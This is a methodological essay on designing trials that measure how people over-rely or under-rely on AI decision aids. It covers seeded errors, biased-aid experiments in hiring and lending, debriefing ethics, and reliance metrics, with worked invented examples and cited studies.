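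The experimenter also has to decide how serious the errors should be, and should include some that are both serious and subtle. A misplaced decimal point is easy to miss but can turn a safe dose into a lethal one, while a garbled patient name is obvious and may do no harm. If every serious error in a trial is easy to see, the results will overstate how well reviewers catch serious errors.

The format of a wrong cue also affects how often people make errors. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for targets while wearing an augmented-reality headset that gave them cues. Without cues, they made errors about 30 per cent of the time. A wrong icon cue raised this to 60 per cent, and wrong cues that marked a location raised it to about 92 per cent. A trial should therefore show the system's errors in the format that the real product uses.

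All of this assumes that a reviewer can recognise an error from a single case, which may not be possible when the system's fault is treating groups of people unequally.

### How many errors, and when

People use an aid less after seeing it fail, but perhaps they don't cut back as much as they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would break even at 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20, though the bids may also reflect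 participants' doubts about their own ability to write instructions for it.

The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) did find an effect of difficulty. Participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks at about 95 when it missed nobody, around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, and 56 when it missed people who were easy to see. One obvious error early in a trial may therefore change how participants respond for the rest of it.

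A high error rate makes a trial unlike real use, because few organisations would keep a product that failed on half its cases. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites a review which found that aids less than about 70 per cent accurate tend to leave people no better off than working alone, although the aid in its own experiment helped at exactly 70 per cent. If participants notice that an aid is often wrong, they will check its answers more than users of a good product would, and the trial will underestimate over-reliance. This matters less in a trial as short as Marcoccia's, where people saw at most six answers and had little chance to learn how bad the advice was.

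Rare errors are probably harder to catch. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a failure reduced people's accuracy more when the automation was otherwise highly reliable. They did worst at the first failure, and may have adjusted with experience. This brief account of one experiment is weak support for a general rule.

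Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar effect of recent experience. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the comparison across all tasks showed no benefit from having seen a failure. Fixes also rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice could account for some of that rise, but people who have just learned that their aid misses defects are no longer typical users.

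In a trial meant to resemble everyday use, the aid should be right for long enough that people settle into a routine before the first error. The experimenter should vary the position of that error from person to person, and report results for it separately from those for later errors. However, if an aid fails on one case in 100 and each participant reviews 50, about 60 per cent of participants will never see an error. Planting exactly one error in each person's 50 cases doubles the failure rate but keeps errors rare, and every participant provides one useful observation.

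### What participants know about the aid

Participants' expectations of the aid determine whether following it is sensible. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), 51 students inflated a virtual balloon that could burst. Before each round, the screen showed whether the warning system's reliability was high, medium or low, which meant an 80, 50 or 20 per cent chance of a warning. Stating the exact rate lets an experimenter work out the best strategy and measure how far people depart from it, but users of real products seldom know the rate for the case they are dealing with.

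A general warning is closer to normal practice. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. Participants who are told nothing will judge the assistant by their experience of other systems, and someone who uses a good chatbot every day may reasonably expect this one to be good too.

In a trial for a purchaser, it is best to tell participants what the product's users would learn from its training and manual. The experimenter can then find out whether participants over-trusted the aid by asking them at the end how often they thought it was right, as Skitka did. Announcing that an aid is 95 per cent accurate and then making it wrong half the time is a mistake, because people who follow the aid are acting sensibly on what they were told, so the trial measures their trust in the experimenter.

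### Deception and debriefing

In most of these experiments, researchers withhold the fact that they have planted errors, because participants who knew would look for them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

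An experimenter should therefore first consider whether a real model's own mistakes would be enough, since participants can be shown those without being told anything false. If they wouldn't, leaving something out is better than lying. The warning that Dong's experts received was true and omitted only that the researchers had planted some of the errors. Deceiving participants needs a stronger justification when they may be frightened, as in an experiment that used an evacuation robot in a staged emergency, than when the subject is film trivia.

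The code also requires researchers to explain any deception to participants, preferably as soon as each person finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and to let them withdraw their data. Shaw and Nave, and Anthis and colleagues, state that they debriefed their participants, but Marcoccia and colleagues do not describe any debriefing. Debriefing matters more for a medical student who has read a false warning about a safe drug, and may remember it on a ward, than for someone who believes that a fictional football team plays in yellow.

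A good debriefing lists each wrong answer that the participant saw, next to the right one and the evidence for it, because people told only that "some answers were wrong" have to guess which. The experimenter can then ask a question or two to check whether the participant has understood the correction. People who leave an online experiment early need the same list, so the experimenter should arrange at the start how to reach them. If participants might tip off others who have yet to take part, the experimenter can delay explaining the method, but should correct any dangerous falsehood at once.

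Participants may also leave with false beliefs about themselves. Researchers should tell anyone who missed every planted error that the errors were designed to be easy to miss, and how many other people missed them. No one should lose money by trusting advice that the experimenter knew to be wrong. In Marcoccia's paid groups, six wrong answers cost a participant 60 cents, and the basic fee was £0.30. An experimenter can offer the incentive during the task and pay everyone the full bonus afterwards.

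If the trial used a real product, participants also need to know which mistakes the product made and which the experimenter added. Otherwise a radiologist may go back to work distrusting a program for errors it never made.

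## Making the system biased

To seed an error, an experimenter needs a case with a known right answer, but an aid that treats groups unequally may not give a wrong answer in any single case. For example, if two job applicants are equally good and the employer can interview only one, recommending either is reasonable. The aid is unfair if it keeps favoring the same group in such cases, and a reviewer can discover that only by comparing many recommendations.

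Even a large bias is hard to notice this way. Suppose an aid recommends 60 per cent of the applicants from group A and 40 per cent of equally qualified applicants from group B. A reviewer who sees ten applicants from each group has about a one in four chance of seeing the aid recommend at least as many from B as from A. The experimenter therefore measures how far the aid changes the share of each group that reviewers select, rather than counting the bad recommendations they catch.

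### Comparing selection rates

The experimenter starts with applicants who are alike in everything relevant to the decision but belong to different groups. For example, two CVs might show equally good work histories under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Swapping the names for half of the participants ensures that any remaining difference between the CVs affects both groups equally. The experimenter then randomly assigns participants to a biased aid, a fair aid or no aid, and compares the selection rates.

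The no-aid group shows the reviewers' own bias. The fair-aid group is necessary because any aid that draws attention to qualifications may change who gets selected, even if it ignores group membership. The difference between the biased-aid and fair-aid groups is the effect of the aid's bias.

In an invented example, reviewers working alone select 50 per cent of each group. An aid recommends 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Reviewers follow the aid in 80 per cent of cases and otherwise decide as they would alone. They therefore select 58 per cent of group A (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50) and 42 per cent of group B (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50), so human review reduces the aid's 20-point gap only to 16 points.

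The same arithmetic applies to reviewers who are biased themselves. If they favour group A by 10 points when working alone, and follow a fair aid in 80 per cent of cases, their gap shrinks to 2 points. Following an aid can therefore spread bias or reduce it, depending on whether the aid or the reviewer is more biased.

Experimenters should distinguish following the aid from agreeing with it, because reviewers who ignore the aid may still happen to reach the same decision. In the invented example, reviewers follow the aid in 80 per cent of cases. Their own decision matches its recommendation in half of the remaining cases, so they agree with it in 90 per cent of cases overall. Reviewers who never looked at the aid would still agree with it half the time.

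### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals with a biased AI, a fair AI or no AI. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also borrowed 100 points, knowing they would grow to 300, and decided how much to repay, if anything. These tasks gave every applicant a real score as an employee and as a borrower.

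The researchers used these scores to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The biased ones, which the researchers called "generic", also used gender and nationality. These models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the biased one. Human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Both AIs gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it.

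The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the project, explains that experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants. The experiment therefore tests whether people resist a bias they know about, which should be easier than resisting a hidden one.

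The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when an AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If they would otherwise have split evenly, following the AI in one case out of ten would produce that 55 per cent. The professionals did not follow the fair AI more often than the biased one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

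Ignoring the AI cost the professionals money. Bankers with the biased AI chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, but would have got 120 by following its recommendations. Bankers with the fair AI got 107 points and would have got 115. The models were trained on the same 528 applicants, so the gain from following them would probably be smaller with new applicants.

**Gender.** Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 per cent of the time, according to the regression in the full report. This preference disappeared among those who had the fair AI. With the biased AI, choices also shifted towards men, but the researchers' accounts differ on how far. The conference paper and the report's summary state that the AI produced discrimination against women. The report's results chapter states only that it reduced discrimination against men, and describes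 a reversal only among male professionals.

There is also reason to be cautious about the fair AI's apparent success. People who follow a fair aid in a tenth of cases should lose about a tenth of their own bias, but here all of it seemed to disappear. The preference for women was small to begin with, so its disappearance may be partly due to chance.

Professionals who worked alone tended to choose applicants from their own country. Those who used the biased AI chose Italians less often. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it were as biased against Italians as Germans who worked alone. The report is inconsistent about whether the Italian or the German professionals responded more to the biased AI.

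The researchers also tested a theory that a fair AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce work worth 7 and a man work worth 6. A prejudiced employer hires the man unless the woman's work would be worth at least 2 more. With an accurate AI, the employer sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and may overestimate the difference and hire the woman. In the experiment, however, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without.

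Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with some of them. Many put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI. They wanted guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also thought they were better than an AI at judging how an applicant's characteristics fit together. The participants were volunteers, and too few to show how common such views are. But their answers suggest that a reviewer may notice a bias and accept it because it seems good for business, a motive that could not be identified from the choices alone.

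That motive makes over-reliance harder to define. The biased AI's advice was the more profitable of the two, so professionals who followed it did no worse by the standard that determined their pay, but their decisions were worse if the job includes treating applicants equally, as anti-discrimination law requires. An experimenter should state before the trial which standard applies, because a purchaser who cares only about performance could take the same results as a reason to buy the biased product.

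### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

An American experiment found that people followed biased advice far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for interview. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five CVs. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to men from one other group, who were Black, Asian or Hispanic. For each job, the researchers gave these four candidates work histories that 40 other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed which participants were not paying attention.

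The researchers indicated race through names and through memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union. They simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Participants first chose without advice. They then made three more choices, in random order, with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and reversed the direction for some participants. Severely biased advice recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

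Since participants had to pick three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose both men from one group and one from the other. The table gives the researchers' model-based estimate of the percentage of choices that included both white men, next to the percentage of the AI's recommendations that favoured white men.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
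|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against white men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for white men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against white men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

At the moderate level, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations, but they resisted severe bias slightly. The largest figure, 90.4 per cent, means that participants selected about 95 per cent of the white candidates and 55 per cent of the others, though it is easy to misread as a selection rate. The gap of 40 points is still very large, because the rule of picking three limited it to 50.

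Two features of the design made the advice easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI's recommendations. Each participant also saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, so nobody could have discovered the pattern. The moderate result therefore shows that even a conscientious reviewer who handles only a few cases can't be expected to filter out a bias of that size. It isn't evidence of careless reviewing. Severe bias was easier to notice, because the AI recommended two men of the same race and passed over two equally qualified men of another.

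Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before choosing candidates. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13 per cent. The paper is less definite, because the test's effect differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant.

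These results may differ from the Joint Research Centre's for several reasons. The European professionals were paid for choosing well, knew whether their AI was biased, and had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice. Committing to a view first may have made them less open to advice, as seems to have happened with the veterinary radiologists in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. The American participants received a flat fee and worked under time pressure. They were also mostly choosing between equally matched candidates, whereas the European applicants differed in education, income and interview score. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so a purchaser should not assume that its own staff will behave like either group.

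### After the aid is gone

A biased aid may continue to affect people's decisions after they stop using it. To test this, an experimenter needs a second phase in which everyone works without the aid, including a group that never had it.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments with this design. Participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had the AI repeated its errors and kept making them when they later worked without it. "Bias" here means a consistent mistake about a certain kind of image, not unfair treatment of a group of people.

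The participants could have avoided these errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later paper, reports that the images had clear criteria that people could apply well without help, and that the AI's mistakes were noticeable. The result is therefore stronger evidence of over-reliance than Wilson's moderate condition, where participants had nothing to check the advice against. The later paper's title also reports that warning people about AI error reduces the effect.

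Deference cannot explain errors that people make when there is no advice to defer to. These people must have learned something from the aid, perhaps a wrong rule for telling the images apart. The same paper describes a case study in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers who studied them believed the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves in several kinds of task.

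An experimenter who has the same people work both with and without a biased aid should therefore put the unaided cases first, as Wilson and colleagues did. If the unaided cases come second, what people learned from the aid may carry over into them and make the aid's influence look smaller than it was. Putting them first also has a drawback, since participants may improve with practice or tire by the time they see the aid. Using a separate group with no aid avoids both problems.

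Because of inherited bias, a deployer that withdraws a faulty product may not end the harm. A trial can check for this by having participants work through some cases unaided after the aided ones, ideally days or weeks later, because a lasting effect matters much more than one that fades within the hour.

### Deferring to the aid or agreeing with it

A reviewer who accepts a biased recommendation may be deferring to the aid, or may share its bias and welcome the support. These cases call for different responses. On its page about the Joint Research Centre project, the European Commission suggests that use with bad intentions may require restrictions, while softer measures may be enough for people who mean well.

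Another possibility, between these two, is what researchers call selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it does not. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments. The first, with 605 participants, tested only for automation bias, while the second and third, with 904 and 1,345, also tested for selective adherence. People overruled an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, which counts against blind deference, but in the second experiment they followed its advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. They did much the same when the advice came from a human expert. The pattern did not recur in the third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest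 that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the experiment could not test that explanation. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for people in general.

Selective adherence can create bias even when neither the aid nor the unaided reviewer is biased. In another version of the invented example, a fair aid recommends accepting 50 per cent of each group. Reviewers follow 90 per cent of recommendations to accept someone from group A or reject someone from group B, but only 70 per cent of the opposite recommendations. They still follow 80 per cent overall, but now select 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B.

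An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by reversing the direction of the aid's bias for some participants. The next table uses the same invented rates to show the results to expect from three kinds of reviewer. Each figure is group A's selection rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Reviewers | No aid | Aid favours A by 20 | Fair aid | Aid favours B by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
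| Follow all advice equally | 0 | +16 | 0 | −16 |
| Follow advice more when it favours A over B | 0 | +26 | +10 | −6 |
| Ignore the aid and prefer A anyway | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If a trial included only the aid that favours A, there would be a gap with all three kinds of reviewer, and the experimenters could not tell why. Real reviewers will be a mixture, but the pattern across the four groups still shows which tendency is strongest.

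In Wilson's experiment, the results for high-status jobs resemble the first row. Compared with no advice, advice severely biased in favour of white men raised the share of choices that included both white men by 41 percentage points, and advice severely biased against them lowered it by 40. If participants had selectively followed advice that matched the stereotype, that advice should have had the larger effect.

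One exploratory result even points the other way. Among participants who said afterwards that the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that fitted stereotypes changed choices by only 4 per cent on average, while severe bias that contradicted stereotypes changed them by 49 per cent. Perhaps these people recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the unfamiliar kind. But they rated the importance of the recommendations after choosing, so their ratings may reflect their choices.

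The Joint Research Centre's AI was biased in one direction only, but the Centre's researchers could still compare professionals with different preferences because they had asked about these in advance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals followed the biased AI more often when its bias matched their preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) similarly reports that, in line with those preferences, they "largely ignored" advice. But professionals who paid no attention to the AI would show the same pattern, since someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI biased toward men. Because the professionals' preferences had about as much influence without AI as with it, coincidental agreement explains most of this pattern better than selective adherence does.

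Reviewers' own accounts are not enough to show whether they relied on an aid. In the full report, Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI and how often they chose the applicant it favoured. Professionals who used the biased AI also rated it just as fair as others rated the fair AI, although the researchers had told them that their system took gender and nationality into account.

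## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

In an invented example, a city is considering software that recommends whether to pay or refuse claims for housing benefit. The city first runs a trial in which 60 reviewers each judge the same 40 claims. The experimenter knows the right decision on every claim. Half the reviewers work alone, and the other half see the software's recommendations, which are right on 32 claims and wrong on 8.

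| Claims | Number | No-aid group right | Aided group right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 32 | 80% | 92% | +12 |
| Aid wrong | 8 | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| All | 40 | 80% | 83.6% | +3.6 |

When the aid is wrong, it raises reviewers' error rate by 30 percentage points, yet overall accuracy rises from 80 to 83.6 per cent. On average, an aided reviewer makes 3.84 more right decisions on the 32 claims where the aid is right and 2.4 fewer on the 8 where it is wrong. In a real trial these figures would have a margin of error, which the calculations below ignore. A purchaser needs both the middle and bottom rows to see the harm and the overall benefit.

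Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Averaging the two results would give a drop of less than five points and make the chatbot seem to have little effect.

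The next table defines the common measures and applies them to the city's trial. The values marked "about" are estimates, because the city's reviewers gave no first answers.

| Measure | Formula | City trial, aided group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the aid's output ÷ all decisions | 83.6% |
| Commission error rate | Wrong outputs acted on ÷ wrong outputs shown | 50% |
| Omission error rate | Problems missed when the aid was silent ÷ all problems on which it was silent | Does not apply |
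| Rejection rate for right outputs | Right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown | 8% |
| Harmful switch rate | Right first answers changed to the aid's wrong answer ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | About 37.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | About 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | About 62.5% |
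| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Needs numerical answers |

### Measures that use only the final decision

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to calculate because it does not require knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the aid's recommendations were correct. It also includes decisions that people would have made without the aid. The city's no-aid group never saw the recommendations, but its decisions matched them 68 per cent of the time. The aided group's decisions matched them 83.6 per cent of the time, and only about 16 points of that reflect the aid's influence.

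*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported an agreement rate, and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Neither measure separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

Error rates separate over-reliance from under-reliance if the experimenter uses the right denominator. The city's aided reviewers act on four of the eight wrong recommendations, which is 50 per cent of those recommendations but only 10 per cent of all decisions. The 10 per cent figure would fall if the aid made fewer mistakes, even if the reviewers checked no more carefully, so it reflects both the product and the reviewers. Subtracting the no-aid group's 20 per cent from the 50 per cent shows that the aid added 30 percentage points.

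The city's aid makes a recommendation on every claim, so its failures can't cause omission errors. Skitka's cockpit monitor could cause both omission and commission errors, because it sometimes gave no alert and sometimes gave a wrong directive.

Excessive suspicion can lower both error rates. A reviewer who reports a problem every time will never commit an omission error, and one who rejects every recommendation will never commit a commission error, but neither is useful to the city. An experimenter therefore also needs to measure how often reviewers reject right outputs. Each claim has only two possible decisions, so rejecting a right recommendation is always a mistake. The aided group rejects right recommendations on 8 per cent of the 32 claims, or about 2.6 claims per reviewer. That is slightly more than the 2.4 right decisions per reviewer lost to the aid's mistakes.

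### Measures that need a first answer

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered, saw the advice, and answered again. This lets the experimenter count how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. Here too the result depends on the denominator. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment changed less than 1 per cent of all their answers, but about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's. For changes from right to wrong, the useful denominator is even smaller, because these can happen only when the first answer is right and the advice is wrong.

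In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that apply the same reasoning to both kinds of mistake. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the aid scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so a person has to tell good advice from bad to score high on both.

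Schemmer's two measures also exclude mistakes that the advice did not cause. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The traditional method counts a person as over-reliant whenever wrong advice precedes a wrong final answer, even if the person started with that same wrong answer and never changed it. Schemmer's measures use only the four patterns in which only one of the first answer and the advice was right. They therefore also exclude some real effects, such as when a person gives up a right answer although the advice supported it.

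Without reviewers' first answers, the city can estimate both measures from its no-aid group. On the 32 claims where the aid was right, reviewers working alone would get 20 per cent wrong, or 6.4 claims on average. With the aid they get 2.56 wrong, so the aid corrected 60 per cent of those mistakes. On the 8 claims where the aid was wrong, they would get 6.4 right alone but get only 4 right with the aid, so they kept 62.5 per cent of their correct answers. These estimates assume that right advice never caused a mistake and that wrong advice never corrected one.

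The paired measures can mislead when the experimenter compares people of different ability. A skilled reviewer makes few wrong first answers, and those tend to be on the hardest cases. That reviewer's relative AI reliance may therefore depend on three or four difficult claims, while a beginner's depends on a dozen easy ones. A report should give the number of cases behind each percentage and how often each situation arises in practice. If a product is wrong once in 100 cases, a small drop in relative AI reliance may cause more wrong final decisions than a large drop in relative self-reliance.

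Weight of advice applies to numerical answers. Suppose a reviewer first sets a weekly payment at £100, sees the aid propose £140, and settles on £110. The reviewer has moved £10 of a possible £40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

The formula gives unreliable results when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advice is £140 and the reviewer moves from £139 to £137, the weight is −2, and one such value can distort a group's average. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone compromised, or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it, so the experimenter should report the distribution of weights.

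The right weight depends on the case. If the advice and the first estimate are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5. It should be close to 0 if the reviewer can see that the aid has misread the rent, and close to 1 if the reviewer has misread it. Experimenters should therefore calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

### Comparing people with the best use of what they knew

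None of these measures shows how well the reviewers could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable that information is, and always chooses the option with the best expected result. It divides people's shortfall into the loss from following the aid too often or too seldom overall and the loss from failing to tell when the aid is right from when it is wrong.

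To apply this to the city, the experimenter has to specify what the reviewers knew. Suppose first that an ideal reviewer knows only the aid's verdict and his or her own. The aid and the no-aid group are each right on 80 per cent of claims, and the no-aid group does equally well whether the aid is right or wrong. When the two verdicts conflict, each is therefore equally likely to be right, and no rule for choosing between them can beat 80 per cent. The aided group scored 83.6 per cent, so its members must have used information beyond the two verdicts.

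They probably relied on how sure they felt. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to checking tasks. The theory assumes that the strength of a person's evidence varies from case to case along a bell curve. An ideal reviewer accepts the aid's recommendation when their own evidence is weak, and overrules it only when that evidence points strongly the other way. The table compares simpler strategies with an ideal reviewer who has the same ability as the no-aid group.

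| Strategy | Right on the 32 | Right on the 8 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follow the aid | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Aided group | 92% | 50% | 83.6% |
| Ideal reviewer | 95% | 51% | 86.3% |

The ideal reviewer lets through 49 per cent of the aid's mistakes, almost the same share as the aided group did. A commission error rate of 50 per cent therefore does not by itself prove over-reliance. If people with this ability and this aid were suspicious enough to catch more of the mistakes, they would also reject too many correct recommendations.

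The aided group still falls 2.7 points short of the ideal. It accepts 83.6 per cent of the recommendations, while the ideal reviewer accepts 86 per cent. An ideal reviewer limited to accepting 83.6 per cent would score 86.2 per cent, so relying too little accounts for about 0.1 points of the shortfall. The other 2.6 points come from accepting and rejecting the wrong recommendations.

Signal detection theory has a measure for this ability to tell them apart:

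sensitivity = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. The aided group's sensitivity is 1.41, and the no-aid group's is 1.68 if the experimenter scores its decisions against the recommendations it never saw. So the aid made reviewers more willing to accept its recommendations, which was sensible, but worse at telling good ones from bad. We would expect the second change if some reviewers left part of the checking to the aid. It could also arise because some were more cautious than others, since pooling their decisions lowers the group's measured sensitivity.

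This calculation treats what the reviewers noticed as fixed. If each claim's file contained a document that exposed the aid's mistake and took a minute to read, they could have noticed far more. The ideal would then be close to 100 per cent, and most of the mistakes they let through would count as over-reliance. An experimenter who uses the decision-theoretic approach must therefore say whether the ideal reviewer knows only what the real reviewers noticed or everything they could reasonably have looked up.

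The ideal also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the aid's wrong recommendations are mostly refusals, accepting them may leave families unable to pay the rent, while mistakes on the other claims may only lose the city money. The aided group's overall advantage disappears once a mistake on one of the eight claims does 1.6 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 32.

### Evidence that people follow AI too little

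Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal of this kind. They had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes without. They measured accuracy against the judgements of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants, and an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them.

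Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved towards them, closing about 18 per cent of the average gap, but their accuracy did not improve on average. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model has this form:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal decision-maker would have b and d both equal to 1. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, b, the weight on the AI's evidence, was 0.26, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own evidence, was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the AI supplies separate evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The correct answer is 80 per cent, but a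 radiologist with these weights would reach only 38 per cent. In the other two versions, the weight on the AI's evidence was also much lower than the weight on the radiologists' own.

Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would, on its own, have reduced their benefit without causing harm. But the radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own readings. Both came from the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly repeated what the radiologist had already seen. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal decision-maker would have lowered them. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' accuracy, uncertain predictions reduced it, and the two effects cancelled out.

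The estimates of b and d depend on assumptions about what the radiologists knew, because nobody can directly observe what a person sees in an image. The researchers also chose their method of estimating and comparing the models after registering the experiment. But the finding of no average benefit does not depend on the model, and it held under several other definitions of the right answer.

The 372 Danish physicians in the experiment by Huang and colleagues also seemed to rely too little on AI, since they responded 41 per cent less to it than to an equally accurate dipstick test. Equally accurate evidence deserves equal weight, so at least one response was mistaken. This comparison alone does not show which, since the physicians might have relied too much on the dipstick.

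The average also hides the fact that about a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. If that third had not responded at all, the same average would mean that the others responded only about 12 per cent less than the dipstick group. An experimenter who reported only the 41 per cent might recommend a little more encouragement for everyone, even though most of the shortfall came from a minority. The physicians who ignored the AI worked at clinics that used less technology, but their clinical practice and prescribing were similar to those of the others.

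Physicians who did use the AI also made mistakes. They overlooked that positive and negative results were not equally informative. When they saw the AI's result alongside another result that added no new information, they counted the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did. The researchers conclude that these mistakes led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

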